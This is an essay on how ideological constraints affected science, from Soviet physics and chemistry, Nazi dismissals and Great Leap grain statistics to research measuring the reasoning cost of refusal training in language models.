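Lenin supplied the Soviet charge in *Materialism and Empirio-Criticism*, which he wrote in 1908 and 1909 against fellow Russian Marxists who had adopted the ideas of the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach. In Lenin's terms, a materialist holds that objects exist outside the mind, whereas an idealist regards them as combinations of sensations. He accused one school of modern physicists of sliding into "physical" idealism by doubting that their theories reflect an objective reality. Pechenkin relates in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* (2025) that Soviet students later learned philosophy from Lenin's book, and that authors writing about the modern world view were supposed to quote it.

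Quantum mechanics was an easy target because, in the Copenhagen interpretation that Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg developed, the theory's central quantity represents what an observer knows about a particle, not the state of the particle itself. To a reader of Lenin, this looked like idealism. In April 1948 Alexander Maksimov, a philosopher at Moscow State University, wrote in a literary newspaper that Bohr's philosophy belonged on the garbage heap. Maksimov wanted to discard relativity, but not quantum mechanics as a whole. In 1952 he told readers of the navy's newspaper, *Red Fleet*, that Einstein's views on space, time and energy contradicted the foundations of natural science. Some physicists agreed. Arkady Timiriazev, a professor at the same university, had argued at a national conference in 1934 that an American's experiments refuted relativity.

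Giving up an interpretation of a theory harms physics much less than giving up the theory itself. Physicists can replace the Copenhagen interpretation with another one without changing any predicted measurement, but they need relativity to make correct predictions about fast-moving particles. For example, Newton's formula implies that an electron accelerated through a million volts travels at almost twice the speed of light. Relativity gives 94% of the speed of light, and a particle accelerator designed using Newton's figure would not work.

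Dmitry Blokhintsev, a theoretical physicist who worked on the Soviet nuclear project, gave up one interpretation of quantum mechanics for another in his university textbook. The first edition followed Heisenberg. In the second, published in 1949, he rejected the "idealistic conceptions" widespread abroad and presented quantum mechanics as a theory about large collections of particles, whose statistics do not depend on any observer. This is a respectable position, and readers still learned to calculate correctly. The book became one of the most popular Russian textbooks on the subject and appeared in several other languages.

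But they were less likely to get a fair account of Bohr's view, and the argument between physicists became more dangerous. When Vladimir Fock, an eminent theorist, criticized the new interpretation in 1952, Blokhintsev replied that Fock's position was fraught with idealism. Pechenkin points out that most scientists would have understood this as an accusation, because idealism was the ideological enemy. He judges that the campaigns encouraged conformism and narrowed research but did not destroy much of it.

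### The conference planned for 1949

After Lysenko's victory at a meeting in August 1948, some physicists hoped for a similar meeting in their own field. Kojevnikov, in *President of Stalin's Academy*, traces the plan for this meeting to a feud between physicists at Moscow State University and those at the Academy of Sciences. The professors complained that the academicians, who had more prestige and money, monopolized the journals. The academicians accused the university of protecting bad science. In 1944 the university's physicists had refused to elect Igor Tamm to the chair of theoretical physics, which he had organized and held before the war.

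In November 1948, the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education drafted a letter asking the party leadership to permit a conference on idealism in physics. Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences, who was to co-sign the letter, added a phrase giving the academy's physicists a role in the conference. Kojevnikov interprets this as an attempt to prevent a repeat of August, when Lysenko had arranged the result in the agricultural academy before the Academy of Sciences could react.

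An organizing committee then held 41 sessions in three months. The university's supporters attended at least twice as often as their opponents and spoke at least three times as much. They searched their colleagues' books for idealism. From the end of January, when *Pravda* began a campaign against "cosmopolitans", most of them Jews, for lacking patriotism, they could also accuse colleagues of cosmopolitanism. In his draft speech, Vavilov objected to the words "spontaneous" and "annihilation" as philosophically incorrect, but the committee found the draft too mild and asked him to sharpen his criticism of Soviet physicists.

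The committee's draft resolution accused several of the country's most distinguished physicists of ideological faults. It charged Lev Landau and Abram Joffe with servility to the West, Pyotr Kapitza with cosmopolitanism, and Yakov Frenkel with spreading idealistic ideas. It also called for new editorial boards at the journals, and for more graduate students and research money at the universities. Nobody on the committee called quantum mechanics itself idealistic. Kojevnikov concludes that the conference would have changed who held power in Soviet physics without banning any theory. The change might still have done serious damage, depending on whom the new leaders appointed.

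The organizers had invited about 600 people for March 21, but the conference never took place. The usual explanation is that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet nuclear project, went to Lavrentiy Beria, who supervised the project for the party leadership. Kurchatov supposedly told him that the bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics, and that the conference would disrupt the work. In this account, Beria, and perhaps Stalin, then stopped the conference. Some historians have accepted the story, but it comes from physicists' later recollections.

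Kojevnikov found no document that supports this account and gives several reasons to doubt it. Nobody could safely argue, even in private, that correct philosophy might harm correct physics. Kurchatov had little standing in March 1949, since the first Soviet bomb test was still five months away. The documents show a more ordinary decision. On April 2 the minister of higher education proposed May 10 as a new date, this time without Vavilov's signature. A week later the head of the party's propaganda department told the Central Committee's Secretariat that the conference was badly prepared and should be postponed, without suggesting a new date. The Secretariat agreed, apparently without much discussion, and an official later filed the plans with a note that it had "canceled" the meeting.

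The lack of documents is weak evidence against the Kurchatov story, because a spoken warning about a secret weapon might leave no trace. But Kojevnikov's alternative is also partly conjecture. He suspects that Vavilov privately arranged the vague wording. Vavilov apparently attended the Secretariat's meeting, where he proposed making the committee's chairman, Alexander Topchiev, a full member of the academy. This may have been part of a bargain. Pechenkin says only that no document explains the cancellation. The conference therefore doesn't prove that the bomb saved Soviet physics.

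A later episode is better evidence. After Maksimov's article in *Red Fleet*, a group of prominent physicists complained about him in a secret letter to Beria, which historians have since found in the archives. The country's main philosophical journal printed a paper by Maksimov, but it put a long essay by Fock first, titled "On the ignorant criticism of theoretical physics". Maksimov published little of importance afterwards. The title of Fock's essay suggests that physicists could get around the difficulty Kojevnikov describes by calling Maksimov ignorant instead of saying that Marxist philosophy harmed physics.

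This was part of the three decades of resistance to philosophical interference that Vizgin (1999) describes in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*. He argues that physicists used their nuclear work to protect themselves in the 1940s and 1950s, and that it saved them from the fate of the geneticists. Kojevnikov's account of the 1949 committee gives this some support even without the Kurchatov story, because he notes that its members left alone those who worked on the bomb.

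### Resonance theory

Chemists had no comparable protection, and their conference did take place. The dispute was about resonance theory, which describes molecules that no single bond diagram can represent accurately. Benzene, for example, has a ring of six carbon atoms, which chemists can draw with alternating single and double bonds in two ways. Neither drawing is right, because all six bonds in the ring are the same length. Resonance theory treats the molecule as a blend of the two drawings, and chemists can use this description to estimate its properties.

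In 1949, Gennady Chelintsev, an organic chemist at a military academy, objected that resonance theory reduced chemistry to physics, which Friedrich Engels had placed on a different level of nature. The same year, V. M. Tatevskii and M. I. Shakhparonov, two young chemists at Moscow State University, called the theory Machist because it built a molecule out of structures that exist only in the mind. Their objection is partly right, since the separate structures do not correspond to anything in the flask. But the same reasoning would also rule out much of quantum mechanics, which describes a state as a combination of simpler ones. Further articles came from chemists who, according to Pechenkin, did not know quantum mechanics and did not want to learn it.

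The Institute of Organic Chemistry debated resonance theory in February 1950, and a national conference met in Moscow in June 1951. Supporters of the theory lost part-time jobs, and for a while the leading journals did not publish their articles. Alexander Nesmeianov, who became president of the Academy of Sciences in 1951 after Vavilov's death, tried to prevent more serious dismissals. Pechenkin considers the conference fruitless for the critics and remarks that scientists suffer such setbacks even without an ideological campaign. In 1973, two chemists at Nesmeianov's institute predicted fullerene, a hollow molecule made entirely of carbon, which Pechenkin cites as a sign that theoretical chemistry recovered.

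A success 22 years later is weak evidence about the losses in the meantime. There is no record of what a chemist who avoided quantum methods in 1951 would otherwise have discovered, and Pechenkin does not compare Soviet chemistry with chemistry elsewhere. He does report that the ideological disputes did not lead to arrests, executions or even significant changes of personnel in either quantum physics or quantum chemistry.

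Even without a doctrine about relativity, Soviet physicists were not safe. In 1931 the police arrested Pyotr Lazarev, who directed a physics institute in Moscow, for "wrecking", a common charge of sabotage. The authorities closed his institute and sent him into exile, though he was back at work the following year. In October 1950 Joffe resigned as director of the Leningrad institute he had led for decades, which Kojevnikov connects with the government's turn against Jews.

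### Why Aryan Physics failed

The German campaign against modern physics also came partly from within the profession. The Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark led a movement called Aryan Physics, which demanded an end to Jewish influence on the subject. The mathematician Ludwig Bieberbach claimed that Aryans and Jews produced different kinds of mathematics. The Nazi government hated Jews and had driven Einstein out, but it welcomed these ideas less than one might expect.

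Gordin and colleagues explain that the Aryan physics movement offered nothing the government wanted. Nazi leaders who despised science had no more interest in an Aryan version, and officials who cared about technology supported the people who could deliver it. Ludwig Prandtl, an applied mathematician, could design wind tunnels. Heisenberg, whose theories the movement attacked, offered his expertise on nuclear weapons. Both men persuaded powerful patrons that their work would help Germany win wars, and the Aryan physicists could not make a similar case.

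The established physicists won, but they had to cooperate more closely with the regime. According to Gordin and colleagues, the main effect of "Aryan Science" was to push other scientists to make themselves useful to the regime more quickly. These scientists remained capable, but the defeat of Aryan Physics is weak evidence that they were dependable. A physicist who wins protection by promising a weapon has a motive to exaggerate how soon it will be ready. Germany never built an atomic bomb, so Heisenberg's nuclear work gained him support before anyone could test the result, much as Lysenko's promises of grain had done for him. Prandtl's position was more secure because wind-tunnel predictions could be checked against the performance of actual aircraft.

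### Measuring the dismissals of 1933

On April 7, 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that removed political opponents and Jews, including people with only one Jewish grandparent, from the civil service, which included most professors. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses the dismissals to study how much doctoral students depend on their professors. This is normally hard to measure, because the best students choose the best departments and might have succeeded anywhere. The law abruptly changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students.

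Waldinger studied German mathematics departments, where 41 of 224 professors, or 18%, lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and Berlin 5 of 13, while many other departments lost nobody. In 1934 the Nazi education minister reportedly asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how the subject was doing there without the Jews, and Hilbert answered, "There is really none any more." Waldinger also counted later citations to the articles each professor had published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932. The 41 who lost their posts accounted for 47% of these citations, far more than their 18% share of the professors.

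The data cover all 690 students who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere. Aachen lost three of its seven mathematicians, but its average faculty quality rose because the three had been cited less than their colleagues. Because faculty quality changed differently across departments, he could estimate its effect separately from permanent differences between universities.

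He reported his results for a one-standard-deviation change in faculty quality, which is roughly how far a typical department is from the average. The table shows how a fall of that size would affect the average student in his data.

| Outcome for a doctoral student | Average | Estimated effect of the fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | −13 points | 11% |
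| Became a full professor | 19% | −10 points | 9% |
| Had any later citations | 30% | −16 points | 14% |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | −6.3 | 4.9 |

These large effects reached students whose work had no connection with race or politics. Some of the harm may have come from losing contacts, since a famous supervisor can recommend a student to editors and hiring committees. The dismissed professors could rarely keep supervising from abroad. Waldinger found that most mathematics posts took years to fill, although Gordin and colleagues write that competent scientists soon filled the vacancies. One reason for the delays was that a state would not pay a new professor while it was still paying the old one's pension.

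Waldinger's estimates measure the effect of losing good teachers, which limits what they can show about ideology. His calculation removes whatever affected all students who graduated in the same year. Nazi university policies applied throughout the country, so if political lectures or fear of informers made every student worse at mathematics, his estimates would not show it. He quotes a historian's estimate that about 79% of the dismissed mathematicians were Jewish, so most lost their posts because of their ancestry.

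The professors who stayed seem to have been less affected than the students. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that losing colleagues in the same department, even outstanding ones, made the remaining scientists less productive. This does not rule out harm to scientists who lost close collaborators at other universities.

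Departments nevertheless suffered for a long time. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. Dismissing leading scientists did the most harm because they attract other successful scientists. This helps to reconcile the results, since a department could decline even if its remaining professors worked as well as before, because it lost the output of those who left and then recruited less able people.

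These studies and the Soviet disputes together suggest that removing people did more damage to physics and mathematics than telling those who remained what to profess. The evidence on the Soviet side is weaker, because Waldinger measured the effect of dismissals, whereas the claim that doctrine did little harm to Soviet physics rests on historians' judgement of what physicists later achieved.

### How much military use explains

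The simplest explanation for the survival of physics is that dictators wanted weapons. The German case and the physicists' 1952 letter to Beria both fit this explanation well. If that were the whole explanation, scientists in fields without military value could expect little protection.

Vizgin reports that Soviet physicists had already defended relativity and quantum mechanics successfully in the 1930s, and that this victory made the later atomic project possible. Nuclear fission was discovered only at the end of 1938, so the prospect of a bomb can't explain most of that earlier success. Gordin and colleagues suggest that physics was protected at first because it promised no quick solution to the country's problems, which gave the leadership little reason to intervene.

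Linguistics is another difficulty for the military explanation. Nikolai Marr's "new doctrine on language", which had revolutionary and anti-Western credentials, was the field's counterpart to Lysenko's biology. In June 1950 Stalin intervened personally in the debate, and the field returned to traditional comparative linguistics, which was not needed for weapons. Kojevnikov counts five large ideological discussions that attracted Stalin's attention and hundreds of smaller ones, and finds no consistent principle behind who won. A field could therefore escape by luck, so one or two survivals are weak evidence about what protects a science.

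Agriculture shows that a state's need for a working theory is not enough without a decisive physical test of whether the theory works. Stalin's government needed grain at least as urgently as it later needed a bomb, but harvests did not clearly expose Lysenko's failures. A bomb that does not explode is much harder to explain away. So is a failed software test when developers use automatic checks to reward an AI model in training.

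Weapons projects usually combine need with decisive tests, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two by comparing whole sciences. Differences within physics are more informative, because they involve the same government and often the same people. Blokhintsev worked on nuclear weapons and still rewrote his interpretation of quantum mechanics, which no experiment could contradict, while the equations stayed the same. Cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole, was also more exposed than nuclear physics. Kojevnikov mentions that theories allowing a finite universe met criticism and possible rejection on philosophical grounds, and astronomers at the time had no quick way to settle the question. This pattern supports the idea that tests matter independently of need, but not conclusively, because Lenin had reserved the technical problems of physics for experts and left interpretation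 to philosophers. The doctrine itself therefore already put the most pressure on areas that lacked tests.

Neither the state's need for scientists nor experimental tests protected the people whom the German government dismissed in 1933. The government began to value scientists mainly with rearmament, especially from 1936, when most of the dismissed mathematicians had already left the country. Their emigration also caused no experiments to fail, whereas a false formula can ruin an experiment within days. The loss appeared years later, in dissertations that the best journals did not publish and in professors whom the departments could no longer attract.

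## Grain statistics in China's Great Leap Forward

The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialize China within a few years while raising its harvests to record levels. Officials reported enormous crops that did not exist, and the state relied on these reports when it took grain from the villages. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed more people than any other famine in history.

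Soviet officials had struggled to learn how well Lysenko's seed treatment worked, because that required a careful comparison of fields. Measuring a harvest is easier, since it takes only a set of scales. Prendergast's model of yes-men predicts flattery where the truth stays hidden, so the Chinese case raises the question of how a government could fail to learn how much grain had been harvested when millions of farmers knew.

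### How a low figure became disloyal

In 1957 Mao invited open criticism of the Communist Party and got far more than he expected. The party responded in June with the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which labelled nearly half a million people "rightists" and took away their jobs and freedom. In *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, He and Wu (2025) found that government officials made up an average of 60% of the victims in the 83 county histories that gave a breakdown. People were labelled mainly for criticising official policy, especially grain procurement, the compulsory purchases the state used to feed the cities.

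In 1958 Mao also forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who were in charge of economic planning, to confess to excessive conservatism, while enthusiasts won promotion. An official who reported an ordinary harvest now risked appearing to doubt the Leap, much as the speakers in Loury's account of self-censorship risk appearing disloyal.

At a party meeting in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a long letter criticizing the Leap and the false reports. Mao purged him. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) relate in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* that his fate frightened local officials into reporting high yields even as harvests fell and villagers starved.

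### From the village to Beijing

Harvest figures passed upwards from the production team through the brigade, commune and county to the province, which reported to Beijing. Suppose a team harvests 100 tonnes and each of these five levels exaggerates slightly, adding 10% to the figure it passes on. The province then reports 100 × 1.1⁵, or 161 tonnes. If the state takes 25% of the reported crop, it collects 40 tonnes, which is 40% of the actual harvest, and the team keeps 60 tonnes instead of 75. If the next harvest falls to 85 tonnes and the report stays at 161, the team keeps only 45.

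False reports had mattered less before the Leap. According to Fan and colleagues, the state kept each area's deliveries fixed from 1955 to 1957, in proportion to its normal yield. In 1958 it began to base them on estimated output for the coming year. According to figures cited by He and Wu, the state took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, from a harvest 13% smaller. The share of the harvest taken therefore rose by about 61%, which happens to nearly match the rise from 25% to 40% in the example.

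The real exaggerations were often much larger than 10%. Officials competed to announce record yields, called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equivalent to 15 tonnes per hectare, about what Lysenko had promised Stalin from branching wheat. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their 1958 output, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong). Together these provinces claimed 2.2 times their real harvest.

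The central government knew about the exaggeration and tried to correct for it. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier responsible for agriculture, told Mao that the corrected national harvest was about 425 million tonnes, and at least 375 million. Statisticians later put it at 200 million. The table compares claims with later estimates. The tonnages for 1959 and 1960 are calculated from the yearly falls that Fan and colleagues report and He and Wu's figure for the 1959 overstatement.

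| Year | Claimed harvest, million tonnes | Later estimate, million tonnes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 375 | 200 | 88% |
| 1959 | about 270 | about 170 | 59% |
| 1960 | some local officials admitted modest falls | under 145 | unknown |

The central government had few other ways to learn how much grain had been harvested. It had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers celebrated the reported record harvests, and local officials staged leaders' inspection tours of the countryside. The national statistics bureau had no local offices and relied on bureaus that local leaders controlled. The national bureau's director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever would please those leaders, but to keep the true figures in case the central government later asked for them.

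Leaders who trusted the claims made the shortage worse. Mao worried about what to do with a surplus and proposed planting less grain. The sown area fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. China's net grain exports reached 4.2 million tonnes that year, the most in two decades.

At least a million people died in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, but Mao heard about the disaster only in October 1960, months after the worst of it. He then sent his own bodyguards to their home villages to report what they saw, apparently because he no longer trusted his colleagues to tell him. Beijing reversed most of the Leap's policies in 1961.

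Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million. The lowest comes from the demographer Ansley Coale, whose analysis of newly released official statistics in 1981 gave the first clear indication of the scale, according to The China Story's *The Mass Line on a Massive Famine* (2014). The range is wide partly because researchers must infer the deaths from population records that the same government kept.

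### Close planting

Some of the enormous claims had a basis in Lysenko's theory that plants of the same species do not compete, which implied that a farmer could sow seed much more thickly and harvest proportionally more. Mao included close planting in the farming programme he promoted in 1958, and communes across the country had to adopt it. But crowded plants do compete for light, water and nutrients, and many of them die or produce little grain.

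A trial on neighbouring plots would have exposed the mistake within a season. But the officials who would have reported the result were competing to announce record yields, so reporting a failed plot was dangerous. The doctrine that plants do not compete also made absurd yields easier to defend, since anyone who believed it had no obvious reason to reject them.

The damage from close planting is hard to isolate. Output fell by about 15% in 1959, but the sown area fell by about 9%, so the yield per hectare fell by about 6%. Bad weather and the movement of millions of farm workers into industry also contributed to the lower yield. Unless something else was raising yields, close planting can explain only a minor part of that year's fall in output. The effect may have been larger in some districts, or in 1958, when national output was roughly flat.

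### How much did false reports contribute?

Economists and political scientists have compared provinces and counties to find out why some suffered much more than others. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) studied the role of ambition by comparing provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. The alternates' provinces had an excess procurement ratio about 3% higher and 1.11 more deaths per thousand people. Kung and Chen concluded that political rank alone could explain about 17% of the excess death rate.

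That result is no longer safe to use. The *American Political Science Review*, which published the paper, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that possible errors in the paper's models and indicators make its core findings "unreliable". The original data are unavailable. Earlier, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared leaders who ranked close to the line between the two kinds of membership and found a procurement gap three times the average gap. This supports the idea that careers mattered, but it comes from one of the original researchers and does not make the 17% estimate reliable.

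He and Wu studied the effects of fear instead of ambition. They collected the number of people purged in each of 1,389 counties during the Anti-Rightist Campaign and followed the counties' grain and death records from 1954 to 1961. They compared a county at the 25th percentile, with 55 victims, to one at the 75th, with 226. During the Leap, the county with more victims was 11 percentage points more likely to be left with less grain than the state's minimum ration for a city dweller. Its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand, compared with 26 in the county with fewer victims.

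Counties with more victims might have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also compared counties on either side of the line that had divided communist from nationalist territory in the civil war. Counties just on the nationalist side, which the communists took later, had more purge victims and more famine deaths. This makes a causal effect more plausible, although officials on the two sides could still have differed in experience or loyalties.

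The evidence that fear produced false figures in particular is weaker. He and Wu found 1,888 announcements of record yields, from 865 counties, in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*. An increase from 55 victims to 226 raised the chance that a county announced a record in a given year by only about 2 percentage points, and this estimate is barely statistically significant. However, such announcements are an incomplete measure, because an official could inflate his reports without appearing in a newspaper.

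In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) give reports a smaller role in explaining the famine. Using corrected production data for 19 provinces, they calculated that after procurement the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day from the 1959 harvest. That is nearly three times their estimate of what people needed to survive, so the famine must have come from unequal distribution. Death rates were also higher in provinces that produced more food per person, but only in the famine years.

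Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state set its grain demands. It fixed them in advance, based largely on harvests at least two years old, and took a larger share from productive regions. In their example, a rich region normally produces 250 tonnes and a poorer one 170, and the state always takes 106 tonnes from the first and 29 from the second. In a normal year they keep 144 and 141 tonnes. If both harvests fall by 20%, the rich region keeps less than the poorer one, 94 tonnes compared with 107, even if everyone has reported honestly.

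To estimate the size of the effect, they calculated how far each province's harvest fell short of what the government would have expected from past production, and how closely deaths followed that shortfall. They estimate that inflexible procurement accounted for 32% to 43% of the famine deaths. They accept that exaggerated reports would have raised the government's expectations and worsened the famine, but argue that a system able to adjust after the harvest would still have prevented the excessive procurement.

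Fan and colleagues reply that the system had been able to adjust. When floods ruined harvests in 1954 and 1956, Beijing took less grain from the affected provinces. They argue that it did not do so in 1959 and 1960 because it did not know that harvests had failed.

They tested this by comparing two flows of grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while from 1958 provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. For every 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest had fallen below its earlier average, provincial officials increased these sales by about 15 tonnes in 1959 and 11 tonnes in 1960. Beijing did not significantly reduce its transfers in response to shortfalls in either year, but in 1961 it cut them by about 12 tonnes for every 100 tonnes lost. Provincial officials were apparently acting on information that Beijing lacked or ignored.

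This comparison is good evidence that local officials knew about the shortage, but weaker evidence that Beijing did not. Fan and colleagues report that the 1958 rules fixed each province's net contribution based on 1957 levels. Transfers might therefore have stayed the same in 1959 even with accurate reports, as Meng and colleagues' explanation would predict. Leaders may also have chosen not to act. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from Chinese state archives that the Leap's failure was quickly evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. A few local officials reported shortages to Beijing in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later the officials falsely reported that the problem was under control.

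Fan and colleagues argue that Mao would not knowingly have let millions of peasants die, because they were the party's base and the deaths later weakened his position. This gives reason to doubt that he knew the full scale of the deaths, but he could have avoided finding out. Prendergast assumes a supervisor who expects flattery and correctly discounts for it. Fan and colleagues suggest that Mao discounted the reports too little because he wanted them to be true.

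The disagreement is largely about whether the state based its 1959 grain demands on past harvests or on new harvest claims. Past harvests alone do not easily explain why it took 40% more grain than in 1957, so the claims, or the ambitions they encouraged, probably mattered a good deal. But Fan and colleagues do not estimate how many deaths false reporting caused. The closest estimates are for procurement. One is Meng and colleagues' 32–43%. Another is a calculation by Kasahara and Li (2020), cited by He and Wu, that excess deaths in 1960 would have been 27% lower under the 1957 procurement policy. Both figures could include some of the harm from false reports, but neither separates it out.

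### Measuring exaggeration from space

One famine cannot show whether such distortion is common. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) looks for it across many countries by comparing official economic growth with satellite measurements of light at night. Light tends to increase with economic activity and is hard for governments to fake. If a dictatorship and a democracy brighten by the same amount but the dictatorship reports more growth, it may be exaggerating.

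Martinez found this pattern even after allowing for many other differences between countries, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A country that grew by 4% would report 5.4%. The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints. In an interview published by the Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he said that the excess lies mainly in public investment and government spending. Figures for international trade, which other countries can check against their own records, show little sign of exaggeration.

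The trade result agrees with the Chinese case, where the government had removed almost every independent check on the harvest. But night-time lights cannot show whether a government's own planners use the false growth figures it publishes for foreigners and voters. If the planners use accurate figures instead, the government's decisions need not suffer. Martinez also does not separate ideology from the other features of dictatorship. His study shows that unchecked official numbers are often inflated, but not that ideological constraints make technical work worse.

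### Was a harvest report a distant task?

Weighing grain is not normally political, but during the Leap an accurate harvest report directly contradicted the protected claim that Mao's policies were producing abundance. Crop reporting was therefore part of the contested topic, and its collapse was not strictly spillover.

He and Wu provide some evidence that the subject of the constraint mattered. They repeated their analysis with two earlier campaigns, one against supposed counter-revolutionaries and one against corruption, which ended before the state introduced compulsory grain procurement in 1953. Neither campaign's intensity predicted more excessive procurement or more deaths during the Leap. If political terror made officials unreliable at everything, the intensity of these campaigns should have predicted both. But the campaigns were older, and one of them mostly targeted people outside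 the government, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The false figures did harm work further from the contested topic. An official arranging grain exports or moving farm workers into steelmaking could calculate perfectly and still reach a disastrous result because he had started from an inflated harvest figure. Kuran's account of hidden knowledge predicts this kind of damage, which reaches people who had no reason to lie themselves. The damage spread only to work that used the false figures. An engineer testing the strength of steel, for example, would not have needed to know the size of the wheat crop.

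The Anti-Rightist Campaign may also have weakened statistics more generally. Meng and colleagues mention that the campaign sent many able officials to re-education in 1958, leaving fewer statisticians and demographers to make projections for 1959. But they do not measure the loss, and Xue's advice suggests that many who remained could still count correctly. After the famine, the statistics bureau recalculated the harvests of the Leap years, and researchers still use the corrected series.

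## Training language models to refuse, and what it costs in reasoning

Developers train almost all commercial chatbots to refuse some requests, such as for help making a bomb. Researchers have measured the side effects of this training more thoroughly than those of any other constraint on AI models. Most of the refused requests are for help breaking the law or hurting people, so the constraint is more moral and legal than political.

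Refusal also differs from professing a doctrine, because a model can refuse to explain how to make nerve gas without saying anything false about chemistry. Studies of refusal training therefore can't test whether reasoning degrades the way it does in Alexander's lightning parable, where a protected falsehood conflicts with other facts. They can still show whether training a new rule into a model makes it worse at algebra. Such an effect would matter for political rules too, since Chinese developers also train models to refuse questions about politics.

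### Measuring the safety tax

Researchers measure the effect by giving a model the same reasoning tests before and after safety training. The drop in accuracy is the safety tax. If the model solved 80% of the problems before and 70% after, the tax is 10 points. If accuracy rises, *SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the tax as zero.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the effect its name in *Safety Tax*. They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Their main example was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary model on worked solutions to hard problems. That training made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more likely to answer harmful questions.

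Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of s1.1-32B on one of two sets of 1,000 refusals. In the first set, DirectRefusal, every example had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The second, SafeChain, had long chains of thought written by a DeepSeek model. They tested the models on AIME (30 mathematics competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

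| Stage of training | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning accuracy fell by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. After DirectRefusal, the model solved 4 of the 30 competition problems, down from 12, and its average was lower than the ordinary model's. These problems require no knowledge of bombs or fraud, so the training harmed performance on tasks far removed from those the model was taught to refuse.

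Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards. One of their own results casts doubt on this, because a DeepSeek model of the same size lost 15.2 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal but only 1.0 after training on SafeChain. They guessed that SafeChain did so little harm because a related model had written it, although the DeepSeek model also still answered 42% of the harmful questions after SafeChain training. Later work has supported this guess better than the conclusion that the trade-off is unavoidable.

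### The wording of the refusals

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the guess on a smaller model, s1.1-7B. Its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on DirectRefusal. They then had the original model rewrite the same thoughts and refusals in its own words, and trained a fresh copy on the result. That copy averaged 48.7% on the reasoning tests. It gave safe answers to 96% of harmful requests, compared with 99.5% for the copy trained on the original wording.

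This experiment is the best evidence that the loss comes mainly from the training method and not from the forbidden content. Both copies learned to refuse the same requests about equally often. If forbidding those subjects had damaged the model's mathematics, both copies should have lost about the same amount, but one lost 39 points and the other 9. In a further experiment with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as Xie and colleagues increased the share of reworded examples from none to all.

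Familiar wording is only part of the explanation. Rewording two other sets of refusals raised the average from 40.7% to 44.1% for one and from 21.1% to 42.3% for the other, still well below 57.8%. Rewording also makes DirectRefusal's identical thoughts more varied, and that variety may itself help.

Xie and colleagues also report that models lost more accuracy when their answers to mathematics problems differed more from their earlier answers. This is weaker evidence, because a model that has become bad at mathematics will write different answers whatever caused the decline. Measuring the training examples beforehand is more informative. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words among which a model has to choose. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, refusals from STAR-1, a popular safety dataset, had a perplexity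 of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for refusals the model had written itself.

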